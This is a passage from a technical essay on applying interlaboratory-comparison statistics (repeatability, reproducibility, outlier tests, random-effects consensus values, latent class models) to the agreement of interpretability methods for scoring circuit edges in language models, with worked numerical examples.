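Analysts plot both statistics for every material. It is normal for some teams to be mostly above average and others mostly below. ISO recommends investigating if one team is on one side of the average for every material and all the others are on the opposite side.

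Two significance tests cover the same ground. Cochran's test divides the largest within-team variance by the sum of them all:

$$C = \frac{s_{\max}^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Analysts apply it first, because it shows whether one team's repeats are unusually scattered. Grubbs' test then checks the most extreme team average. Its statistic $G$ is the largest absolute value of $h$, but the threshold is stricter to allow for having picked the most extreme team.

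ISO calls a result a straggler if its test statistic exceeds the 5% critical value, and an outlier if it also exceeds the 1% value. The analyst looks for a technical cause in both cases. If the analyst finds none, they keep stragglers and normally discard outliers.

### A worked example with five teams

Suppose five teams use EAP-IG to score the same edge of gpt2-small for indirect object identification. Each team does three runs and draws 400 new prompts for each run. All the numbers are invented, and the scores are in units of logit difference.

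| Team | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | $s_i$ | $h$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.020 | −0.50 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.017 | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.017 | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.020 | −0.37 | 0.93 |
| E | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 1.74 | 1.40 |

The five within-team variances are 0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0009. Their average, $s_r^2$, is 0.00046, so the repeatability standard deviation is 0.021.

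The overall average is 0.46. The team averages differ from it by −0.04, −0.01, −0.06, −0.03 and 0.14. The squares of these add up to 0.0258, and dividing by four gives $s_{\bar{y}}^2$ = 0.00645. Then

$$s_L^2 = 0.00645 - \frac{0.00046}{3} = 0.00630 \qquad s_R^2 = 0.00630 + 0.00046 = 0.00676$$

The reproducibility standard deviation is 0.082, about four times the repeatability one, and differences between teams make up 93% of the reproducibility variance.

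Cochran's statistic is 0.0009/0.0023 = 0.39, well below ISO's 5% critical value of 0.684, so no team's repeats are unusually scattered. Grubbs' statistic is 1.743, between the critical values of 1.715 and 1.764, which makes team E a straggler.

With so few teams, even a huge error can barely stand out. For $p$ teams, $h$ cannot exceed $(p-1)/\sqrt{p}$, which is 1.79 for five teams, because an extreme team also inflates the standard deviation in its denominator.

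Suppose the organisers now ask team E what it did, and learn that it interpolated between activations while the other four teams interpolated between inputs. The protocol is at fault, because it specified only "EAP-IG". Team E reruns the analysis with the other version and gets 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. Its new average is 0.45, the overall average becomes 0.43, and $s_{\bar{y}}^2$ falls to 0.00045. The between-team variance is now 0.00030 and the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.028. Differences between teams account for only 39% of the variance, and fresh prompts account for the rest.

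Two single results should differ by less than 2.8 times the corresponding standard deviation about 95% of the time. After the correction, this limit is 0.06 within a team and 0.08 between teams. Two papers that reported 0.41 and 0.47 for this edge, using this method and this many prompts, would not conflict.

Something similar happens in ASTM's own worked example, in which eight laboratories each measured glucose three times in five samples of blood serum. One laboratory reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69 for the same sample. Its $k$ was 2.41, above ASTM's critical value of 2.06, while its $h$ was just under the limit. Correcting that laboratory's entry cut the reproducibility standard deviation for the sample from 3.48 to 2.15. The corrected averages imply that the second reading should have been 138.30, so one wrong digit among 120 results had raised that standard deviation by more than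 half.

Correcting an error with a known cause is easy to justify, but deleting results only because they look extreme makes a method seem more precise than it is. ISO acknowledges this bias, and its part on alternative designs describes robust calculations that need no outlier tests. Sipkens and colleagues generally kept their outliers when estimating how much the laboratories differed. Keeping outliers seems the better default for interpretability, where nobody yet knows how large a normal difference between teams is.

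### Youden's paired samples

The statistician W. J. Youden devised a plot that only requires each team to measure two similar samples once each. A team's two results are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its point. Lines through the medians of the two sets of results divide the plot into quarters.

If random error dominates, the points form a round cloud. If each team tends to measure both samples too high or both too low, the points stretch along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. A single point far from the diagonal suggests a mistake on one of the two samples.

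The pattern follows from the model. If a team's effect $B$ is the same on both samples, then its two results, $x$ and $y$, share $B$ but have separate random errors, so

$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = \sigma_L^2 \qquad \text{Var}(x - y) = 2\sigma_r^2$$

where $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the true variances that $s_L^2$ and $s_r^2$ estimate.

ASTM's glucose data show the diagonal pattern clearly. On the two samples with the most glucose, four laboratories were below average both times and the other four were above average both times. The correlation between the two sets of laboratory averages is about 0.74.

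For interpretability, the pair could be one edge scored on two similar templates of the same task. But a team might handle the two templates differently, and with only one result for each, the plot can't separate that difference from random error.

### Why a deterministic method still varies

EAP gives the same score every time on the same prompts, so repeats without new prompts make $s_r$ zero. Mandel's $k$ and Cochran's statistic then become zero divided by zero. If all five teams use the same prompts and the same code, $s_R$ is also zero, but only because they have all run the same calculation.

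The variation returns when the prompts change. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores and still found that an edge's score varied widely between prompts from the same distribution. The measurand is the average score over all the prompts the task could include, and any dataset contains only some of them.

If single-prompt scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_S$, the average over $N$ independently drawn prompts has a standard deviation of

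$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With $\sigma_S$ = 0.43 and 400 prompts, this comes to 0.021, the repeatability in the five-team example. With 40,000 prompts, it would be 0.002. A repeatability figure for a method like EAP therefore can't be interpreted without the number of prompts. But more prompts wouldn't remove the differences between teams if each team wrote its own prompt templates.

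Code and settings also affect results. Two programs can divide the same model into edges differently or round numbers at different points. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings, including whether to combine scores by mean or median and whether to patch in corrupt or average activations. ASTM calls this a ruggedness test and strongly recommends one before any interlaboratory study, because it shows which settings the protocol has to fix. Interpretability researchers have therefore done some of the preparation for a round robin.

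Fixing the settings in a strict protocol makes the teams agree better, but the reproducibility figure then describes only teams that follow that protocol. It will understate the disagreement between published papers, whose authors chose their own settings.

### Crossing methods, teams, models and tasks

The basic design covers one method at a time. ISO's current edition, from December 2025, leaves designs with several factors to other parts of the standard. Comparing interpretability methods requires one of these, a crossed design in which every team applies every method to every model and task. Each result is then

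$$y = m + M + T + S + MT + MS + TS + e$$

$M$ is the effect of the method, $T$ of the team, and $S$ of the sample, a particular model and task. The paired letters are interactions, effects that appear only in particular combinations. $S$ splits into a model effect, a task effect and their interaction, and $MS$ and $TS$ split in the same way. Any three-way interaction of method, team and sample makes repeat runs differ from the averages that the other terms predict.

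The measured quantity has to exist in every model. An edge in gpt2-small has no counterpart in Llama-3.2-1B, so edge scores need a separate analysis for each model. Circuit error measured at a fixed share of each model's edges would work across all of them.

An invented example shows the difference between a method effect and an interaction. Suppose method 1's circuits have errors of 0.10 on one task and 0.20 on another. If method 2's errors are 0.15 and 0.25, it is 0.05 worse on both tasks, which is only a method effect. If method 2's errors are instead 0.20 and 0.10, the two methods have the same average error, and the differences on each task are entirely due to an interaction between method and task.

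| Component | What a large value would suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeat error | A fresh draw of prompts would change the result |
| Team | Some teams get higher results whatever method they use |
| Method | Some methods give higher results everywhere, so a constant correction could align them |
| Method × team | A method's result depends on who runs it, perhaps because its instructions are loose |
| Method × model, method × task | The gap between methods depends on the sample, so no constant correction would work |
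| Team × model, team × task | Teams handle particular models or tasks differently |
| Model, task | The samples really differ, which isn't error at all |

A single group can estimate every row that doesn't involve the team. Comparing papers by different groups doesn't provide estimates for the team rows, since the papers usually differ in method, prompts and code as well. The method rows apply only to the methods in the study, because organisers choose the methods rather than drawing them at random.

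Crossed studies grow quickly. Four methods, six teams, two models, three tasks and three repeats require 432 runs, though other fields have managed more. Chabirand, Loiseau and colleagues (2017), in *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, compared seven DNA tests for a grapevine disease. In one stage, five laboratories tested 15 blinded samples five times with each method. The full design would have produced 2,625 results, but only two of the laboratories could get results with one method, which left 2,400. Interpretability researchers should expect similar gaps and record them, because a method that most teams can't get to work has a reproducibility problem that variance estimates don't capture.

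The measurement-error view is weakest in the method × model and method × task rows. Calling $B$ an error assumes that all the teams are estimating the same $m$. ISO's model also assumes a single population of results with one peak, and ISO says that two distinct groups need special treatment. If the results cluster by method, and the gap between clusters changes from task to task, a single reproducibility figure would average over what may be two different quantities.

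### From scores to circuits

When the result is a circuit, each edge is either in or out. ASTM's procedure doesn't cover categories directly, but it allows analysts to score a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Many tests in food microbiology also show only whether a bacterium is present. *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods* (Langton, Chevennement and colleagues, 2002) introduced two measures for such tests. Accordance is the probability that two results from the same laboratory agree, and concordance is the probability that two results from different laboratories agree. The International Seed Testing Association's *Langton-accordance and Concordance Tool* treats them as the yes-or-no versions of repeatability and reproducibility.

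If team $i$ includes an edge in $x_i$ of its $n$ runs, the share of its pairs of runs that agree is

$$A_i = \frac{x_i(x_i-1) + (n-x_i)(n-x_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Accordance is the average of $A_i$ over the teams. With $q_i = x_i/n$, the chance that a run from team $i$ agrees with one from team $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = q_iq_j + (1-q_i)(1-q_j)$$

Concordance is the average of $C_{ij}$ over all pairs of teams.

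The corrected scores in the five-team example differ by no more than 0.10, but a cut-off close to them can make the teams look badly divided. Suppose an edge enters the circuit if its score is above 0.415. Teams A to E then include it in 2, 3, 0, 2 and 3 of their three runs. Accordance is 0.73 and concordance is 0.49, so two runs from different teams agree about as often as two coin flips. With the same scores and a cut-off of 0.30, every run would include the edge and both measures would be 1.

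Langton and colleagues also define a concordance odds ratio, which compares the two measures:

$$\text{COR} = \frac{A(1-C)}{C(1-A)}$$

Here $A$ is accordance and $C$ is concordance. The ratio is about 1 if results from different teams agree as often as results from the same team, and above 1 if results from the same team agree more often. In the example with the 0.415 cut-off it is 2.9. Five teams with three runs each are too few to support a strong conclusion from that value, and Langton and colleagues discuss a test of whether accordance and concordance really differ.

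Both measures will be close to 1 when averaged over a whole model, because nearly every edge is outside every circuit. It is better to compare whole circuits using distances that ignore the edges nobody includes.

The variances in the basic model can also come from pairs of results. With equal numbers of repeats, $s_r^2$ is exactly half the average squared difference between two results from the same team, and $s_R^2$ is half the average squared difference between two results from different teams. Replacing the squared difference with a squared distance between circuits extends the calculation to sets. A convenient choice is $1 - J$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index. If $\bar{J}_w$ is the average index for pairs of circuits from the same team and $\bar{J}_b$ the average for pairs from different teams, then

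$$s_r^2 = \frac{1-\bar{J}_w}{2} \qquad s_R^2 = \frac{1-\bar{J}_b}{2} \qquad \frac{s_L^2}{s_R^2} = \frac{\bar{J}_w-\bar{J}_b}{1-\bar{J}_b}$$

Suppose circuits from different teams have an average index of 0.6, as in the case at the start of this section, and circuits from the same team average 0.8. Differences between teams then account for half of the variance, (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6). If circuits from the same team also averaged 0.6, differences between teams would account for none of it, because circuits from different teams would disagree no more than circuits from the same team.

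Ordinary significance tests don't work on these distances, because each circuit appears in many pairs. The analyst can instead shuffle the team labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a team share as large as the real one. The circuits should also be the same size, because a difference in size lowers the index by itself.

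## Consensus values when results disagree

A round robin shows how widely results spread, but readers often want one best value with a realistic uncertainty. ISO's basic design gives every team equal weight, which makes sense when all teams follow one protocol but less sense when they use different methods, because some methods are much more precise than others. In that case, metrologists also use the uncertainty that each participant states. An interpretability team could estimate its uncertainty with the bootstrap, by resampling its prompts many times and taking the standard deviation of the results.

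### The weighted mean and Cochran's test

Suppose $n$ participants report values $x_j$ with standard uncertainties $u_j$ (uncertainties in the form of a standard deviation). If they all measure the same quantity $\mu$, and their stated uncertainties leave nothing out, the usual estimate is the inverse-variance weighted mean:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_j w_j x_j}{\sum_j w_j} \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{u_j^2} \qquad u(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j}}$$

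Halving a participant's uncertainty quadruples its weight in the mean. The formula for $u(\hat\mu)$ doesn't contain the measured values, so it gives the same uncertainty whether the results agree or conflict.

Cochran's $Q$ checks for conflict:

$$Q = \sum_j w_j (x_j - \hat\mu)^2$$

If the assumptions hold, $Q$ averages $n-1$. A much larger value means that the results are more scattered than the stated uncertainties allow.

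With fewer than ten participants, a small $Q$ is weak evidence of agreement because the test often misses real inconsistency. Possolo, Koepke and colleagues warn of this in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one of their examples, four institutes measured the tin in tomato paste and the test found no significant inconsistency ($p$ = 0.27). Yet the confidence interval for the dark uncertainty ran from zero to 8.8 mg/kg, about eight times the typical stated uncertainty. They recommend a lenient 10% significance level because missing dark uncertainty does more harm than a false alarm.

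### The random-effects model

The random-effects model gives each participant a persistent error of its own:

$$x_j = \mu + \lambda_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The participant effects $\lambda_j$ have standard deviation $\tau$, the dark uncertainty. The measurement errors $\varepsilon_j$ have the stated standard deviations $u_j$. This model is close to ISO's, except that participants supply the size of their own random errors.

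The most common estimate of $\tau$ comes from medical statistics, where DerSimonian and Laird proposed it in 1986 for combining clinical trials:

$$\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(n-1)}{\sum_j w_j - \sum_j w_j^2 / \sum_j w_j}\right\}$$

The numerator is the excess of $Q$ over its expected value, and the denominator converts that excess into the squared units of the measurement. The analyst then recalculates the mean and its uncertainty with new weights, $1/(u_j^2+\tau^2)$. When $\tau$ is large, the new weights are almost equal, so no participant can dominate the result just by reporting a very small uncertainty. When $\tau$ is zero, the calculation reduces to the ordinary weighted mean.

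The method's weakness is that it treats $\tau$ as known exactly, although a handful of results can't determine it precisely. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as most appropriate for ten or more participants. For fewer, it recommends a Bayesian version that includes the uncertainty about $\tau$ in the uncertainty of the consensus value. The Consensus Builder, a free web tool, offers both. A guide hosted by the BIPM also describes random effects as the most appropriate model for key comparisons in thermometry.

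*Dark uncertainty* (2012), a brief from a group of chemists called the Analytical Methods Committee, gives two main sources of dark uncertainty. Analysts easily overlook contributions to the uncertainty, and they may unconsciously select the information they use to assess it. A bootstrap over prompts can have the first problem because it can't detect an error that affects every resample in the same way, such as the error from EAP's linear approximation.

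### The Birge ratio and the weighted median

Physicists often multiply uncertainties instead of adding to them. The Birge ratio is

$$R_B = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{n-1}}$$

If the Birge ratio exceeds 1, every stated uncertainty is multiplied by it. The relative weights don't change, so the consensus value stays the same and only its uncertainty increases. This method suits cases where all the participants have underestimated their errors in the same proportion, while a random-effects model suits cases where each has overlooked an error of roughly the same absolute size.

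Another option is to change the assumed shape of the errors. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal one, so it treats results far from the rest as less surprising. Under Laplace errors, the most likely value of $\mu$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_j \frac{|x_j - \mu|}{u_j}$$

This is a weighted median. To find it, the analyst sorts the results and adds up their weights in order until reaching half the total weight. The expression implies weights of $1/u_j$, although Possolo and colleagues give them as $1/u_j^2$, which favours precise results more strongly. Moving an extreme result even further out doesn't shift the median. The basic version doesn't account for dark uncertainty, but analysts can add Laplace-distributed participant effects to the model.

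### The gravitational constant

The Newtonian constant of gravitation, $G$, has been a hard case for all these methods. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, combined 16 measurements of it. The measured values had a standard deviation 4.2 times the median stated uncertainty. $Q$ was 198, against an expected 15, which gives a Birge ratio of 3.6. Three of their estimates, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², were:

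| Treatment | Consensus value | Standard uncertainty | Dark uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birge ratio | 6.67429 | 0.00014 | none (factor of 3.6) |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 0.00056 |
| Laplace, weighted median | 6.67408 | 0.00030 | 0.00127 |

The Birge value is higher mainly because Birge's treatment gives more weight to the two newest results, which have the smallest stated uncertainties. They receive 47% of the weight, compared with 17% under DerSimonian–Laird. Both results come from one team, which used a different method for each, and they differ by almost four times the uncertainty stated for either.

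Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, tested whether the Birge model or the random-effects model fits the $G$ data better. Their test needs two of the 16 results for setup, so they ran it for all 120 possible pairs. The random-effects model fit better in only 13, but the average result corresponds to odds of only about two to one in favour of the Birge model. Bodnar and Eriksson also cite earlier simulations in which random-effects intervals were still reliable when the data came from the Birge model, while Birge intervals were unreliable when the data came from the random-effects model. The random-effects model therefore seems the safer default for a new field.

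The choice of estimator adds its own uncertainty. Merkatas and colleagues compared more than a dozen estimates and found that they varied by about 78% of the typical uncertainty of any one of them. Organisers of a comparison should therefore choose the estimator before they see the results. Koepke and colleagues call it statistical malpractice to try every procedure and keep the most welcome answer.

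Some of the dark uncertainty in $G$ has since turned out to come from ordinary mistakes. One team published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999 and raised it to 6.6723 ± 0.0009 in 2005, after correcting for the air that its masses displaced and for their uneven density. The shift was more than three times the original uncertainty. BIPM researchers applied a density correction twice in their original paper and published a revised value in 2014.

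In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026), a new team used the BIPM's own apparatus, with some modifications, and got a value of $G$ more than 0.02% lower than the BIPM's. Nobody has yet explained the gap, which is roughly ten times the uncertainty of the BIPM result. Schlamminger told The Debrief that this was the first time anyone had repeated a measurement of $G$. The team also discovered a small twisting force, caused by temperature differences and leftover gas in the vacuum chamber, but can't tell how much it biased the earlier result. Rerunning another group's interpretability code may likewise reveal a problem without showing how much it affected the original result.

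### Three ways to measure a line

Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, describe a case closer to interpretability, because it has few methods and each works on a different principle. An industry roadmap asks chipmakers to measure the width of a line on a chip to within ±0.17 nm by 2028. It advises them to get there by combining methods. Dixson and colleagues reanalysed an older comparison of three methods on lines about 13 nm wide:

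| Method | Width, with 95% uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscopy | 12.9 ± 0.3 nm |
| Scanning electron microscopy | 13.4 ± 0.2 nm |
| X-ray scattering | 12.6 ± 0.3 nm |

The scanning microscope's interval doesn't overlap the X-ray interval. The ordinary weighted mean of the three methods' results is about 13.1 ± 0.14 nm, which would appear to meet the roadmap's target. The random-effects model gives 13.0 nm, with an interval from 12.2 to 13.8 nm and a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm. On this analysis, treating the methods as consistent can understate the uncertainty by up to a factor of five.

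Dixson and colleagues also warn against enlarging the stated uncertainties until the results pass Cochran's test. Here the test stops detecting a conflict once 0.25 nm is added, which is only half of the estimated dark uncertainty.

The methods may disagree because they define the line's width differently. Real lines often have sloping sides, so the width could mean the distance across the top, the bottom or some average. X-ray scattering also averages over a larger area than a microscope does. The random-effects model estimates the size of the disagreement but can't identify its cause. Adding more methods would help because unrelated errors tend to cancel, but the comparison still wouldn't reveal an error common to all of them.

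### Judging one participant

In a key comparison, a participant's degree of equivalence consists of its deviation from the reference value and the 95% uncertainty of that deviation:

$$D_j = x_j - \hat\mu, \quad U_{95}(D_j)$$

A result stands out if its deviation is larger than the uncertainty of that deviation. To compare two participants, the organisers report the difference between their deviations, $D_i - D_j$, with its own uncertainty.

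Including dark uncertainty can change whether a result stands out from the consensus. Koepke and colleagues use a comparison in which six institutes measured PCB 28, an industrial pollutant, in sediment. The consensus was 33.6 ng/g, and Canada's institute reported 35.8 with a standard uncertainty of 0.38. Its deviation of 2.2 is nearly six times that uncertainty, but the dark uncertainty among the six was about 1.7, so a deviation would have to exceed 3 to stand out. The tool can also compare each participant with a consensus of the others, so that a participant's own result doesn't affect its reference value.

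Proficiency tests usually use a z-score instead:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{pt}}}$$

Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the assigned value and $\sigma_{\text{pt}}$ is the spread the organisers consider acceptable for the purpose. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory. If the assigned value for an edge were 0.45 and the acceptable spread 0.05, a team that reported 0.30 would have a z-score of −3.

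The z-score ignores the participant's own uncertainty, so a team can't improve a poor score by reporting a larger one. But the score requires a trustworthy assigned value. If the participants' consensus is the only value available for an ordinary language model, a good z-score means only that a method's result is close to the others.

### A consensus score for one edge

In this example with invented numbers, three methods score the same edge in logit difference, with signs aligned. Patching is slow, so it uses the fewest prompts and has the largest bootstrap uncertainty.

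| Method | Score | Standard uncertainty | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| EAP-IG | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

The weights are 625, 2,500 and 10,000, so EAP has 76% of the total. The weighted mean is 0.343 with a standard uncertainty of 0.009, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.36. This interval doesn't overlap any of the three intervals in the table.

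$Q$ is 88.4, against an expected value of 2. The DerSimonian–Laird formula gives

$$\tau^2 = \frac{88.4 - 2}{13{,}125 - 8{,}125} = 0.0173 \qquad \tau = 0.13$$

Adding $\tau^2$ to each variance makes the weights nearly equal, at 53, 57 and 58. The consensus moves to 0.45 and its standard uncertainty rises to 0.077. The 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.60, about nine times as wide as before.

Even that interval is too narrow, because three methods are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. The Consensus Builder offers a correction by Knapp and Hartung, which uses the observed scatter and a wider multiplier for small samples. It widens the interval to 0.07–0.82. The three conflicting methods therefore support the claim that the edge has a positive effect, but the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

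The other treatments do worse here. The Birge ratio is 6.6, which gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.46 with the centre unchanged at 0.34. This interval still excludes the patching score. The basic weighted median is 0.30, the same as EAP's score, because EAP has more than half of the weight.

No formula should replace knowledge of the methods. EAP and EAP-IG approximate patching, so if the measurand is the average patching effect over a stated set of prompts, researchers should ignore the consensus and run patching on more prompts. A consensus value makes more sense when no method has such priority, but the methods must still estimate the same quantity. The formula will produce a number even if they don't, but Koepke and colleagues say that no consensus value can be meaningful if each participant measures something different.

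Researchers can't include learned masks in this average, because mask values aren't in units of the output. They could convert all the scores to ranks, but would lose the sizes of the effects. They could also patch the edges that the mask selects, but the resulting scores would come from patching rather than from the mask.

The choice of scale matters even when results share the same units. Random-effects models assume that a given difference means the same anywhere on the scale, and this assumption fails near a natural limit. Sipkens and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the share of particles that passed through each filter, partly because the ordinary percentages could give absurd standard deviations. Circuit error lies between 0 and 1, so a logit transformation, $\log(p/(1-p))$, would suit it better than the raw figure, provided no circuit scores exactly 0 or 1. Edge scores can be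 negative, which rules out a simple logarithm.

### Combining circuits by vote

A majority vote keeps an edge if more than half of the methods include it. The circuits should first be made about the same size, since a larger circuit contributes more votes for keeping edges.

Inclusion probabilities retain more information. Let $q_{me}$ be the share of method $m$'s bootstrap runs that include edge $e$, and let $\bar q_e$ be its average over the methods. Averaging over methods, rather than over all the runs together, stops a fast method from dominating because it ran more often. The variance of a yes-or-no result then splits into two parts:

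$$\bar q_e(1-\bar q_e) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m q_{me}(1-q_{me})}_{\text{within methods}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (q_{me}-\bar q_e)^2}_{\text{between methods}}$$

where $M$ is the number of methods. Suppose that each of four methods includes an edge in half of its runs. The average is 0.5 and all the variance is within methods, so more prompts might settle the matter. If two methods always include the edge and the other two never do, the average is again 0.5, but all the variance is between methods and more prompts are unlikely to help. A published consensus circuit should therefore give both parts for its borderline edges.

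Koepke and colleagues describe a similar approach for ordinary measurements, the linear pool, which averages the participants' probability distributions. For the three edge scores above, the pooled distribution would have three separate peaks and almost no probability around the weighted mean of 0.34.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A vote gives unreliable methods the same weight as reliable ones. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. They applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. When the approach is applied to circuits, the methods are the raters and the edges are the items they rate.

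The model assumes that each edge belongs to one of two hidden classes, in the circuit or out of it. A share $\pi$ of the edges is in. Method $m$ includes an edge that is in with probability $h_m$, its hit rate, and an edge that is out with probability $f_m$, its false-alarm rate. If $x_m$ is 1 when method $m$ includes the edge and 0 when it doesn't, the probability of a particular pattern of votes is

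$$P(x_1,\dots,x_M) = \pi \prod_m h_m^{x_m}(1-h_m)^{1-x_m} + (1-\pi)\prod_m f_m^{x_m}(1-f_m)^{1-x_m}$$

The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the probability that each edge is in the circuit, such as the share of methods that include it. It uses these probabilities to calculate each method's hit and false-alarm rates, then uses those rates to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

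Suppose the fit gives $\pi$ = 0.02. Method A has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, while B and C each have rates of 0.6 and 0.1. If only A includes an edge, the odds that it is in are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.9}{0.01}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9} = 0.36$$

or a probability of 27%. If B and C include an edge and A doesn't, the probability is only 7%. A majority vote would keep the second edge and drop the first, although the first is about four times as likely to belong.

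The multiplication is valid only if the votes are conditionally independent, meaning that once an edge's true class is fixed, one method's vote gives no information about another's. If C were a near-copy of B, their two votes should count as roughly one. The second edge's probability would then be about 1%, and the model's estimate would be almost six times too high. Related methods such as EAP and EAP-IG may well make the same mistakes.

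Unrelated methods can also violate the assumption, because they all tend to find edges with large effects and miss edges with small ones. Their votes then agree more than they would if each method's hit rate were the same for all edges.

With three methods, the model can usually fit the data perfectly whether or not its assumption holds, so a good fit can't show that the assumption is correct. There are eight possible vote patterns, whose shares give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns. Four methods give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to check the assumption.

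The hidden class is whatever best explains the pattern of votes, so it may not be the true circuit even when the model fits well. If every method favoured edges with large activations, the model could assign all of them high hit rates for finding those edges.

### Testing the consensus circuit

Edges also depend on one another. An edge that carries information into an attention head is useless unless another edge carries it out. Both voting and the basic latent class model treat edges as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence. Resampling the prompts and repeating the whole analysis estimates the uncertainty better than resampling the edges.

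A majority vote can produce a circuit that doesn't work. Suppose three methods all include the edge into a particular head, but each follows a different route from that head to the output. The edge into the head gets three votes and every later edge gets one, so the majority circuit stops at the head. Each of the three original circuits may still reproduce the behaviour, since a task can have several valid circuits.

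The voted circuit is thus a new hypothesis that perhaps no method proposed. Researchers have to measure its faithfulness on fresh prompts and compare it with that of the original circuits at the same size. If the voted circuit does worse, the vote has combined parts that don't work together, and the original circuits are the better result to report.

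## The view that methods answer different questions

A consensus value makes sense only if all the methods estimate the same quantity. On another view of the dispute, attribution methods usually compute different quantities, so their results would differ even with unlimited data and perfect code, and the spread in a round robin wouldn't be error.

### How much attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The team then compared six methods on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs, using six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks.

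Four of the methods use gradients. The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients scores input features the way EAP-IG scores edges, but with a baseline input in place of the corrupt prompt. The other two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values), alter the features and fit a linear model to the outputs.

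For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions of the image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

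Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that adding more would barely change the scores. The defendants' records had only seven features, so the team could run all 128 combinations of them and compute the SHAP values exactly.

Recent models show the same problem. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. They applied five methods to three DNA models that predict whether a transcription factor binds to a given sequence. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for LIME and in silico mutagenesis, which substitutes one DNA base at a time. The lowest was −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how a change at one position alters the model's predictions at others.

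Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 highest-scoring positions. The largest average Jaccard index was 0.494, between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half of them.

The pairs of methods that agree most in this study have similar definitions. LIME and mutagenesis both alter the sequence and record the output. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both divide up the difference between the outputs on the input and on a baseline. But 0.373 is a low correlation for two methods with much the same aim, so different definitions may not explain all of the disagreement.

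Most researchers would never notice such disagreement. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract the methods from 3,575 genomics papers, and 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, controlled the definitions more tightly. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer of gpt2-small using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive.

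For each probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input explained the same output against the same 100 background reviews. On the linear probe, the three methods gave identical scores, which follows from the algebra. On the nonlinear probe, the rank correlations between their scores over 116 features ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The size of that probe's weights had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any method's scores.

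A test on the linear probe showed that its weights still carry information. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature inside gpt2-small and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the change and at about zero with its direction. Probe weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction and had no significant correlation with the size.

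The formula for the scores may explain why. On a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the gap between its average in the test reviews and its average in the background reviews. Both sets are random draws from the same dataset, so the sign of that gap is largely due to chance. A weight describes how the probe's output changes when the feature increases, which is much closer to what the experiment did.

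### One input and four sets of scores

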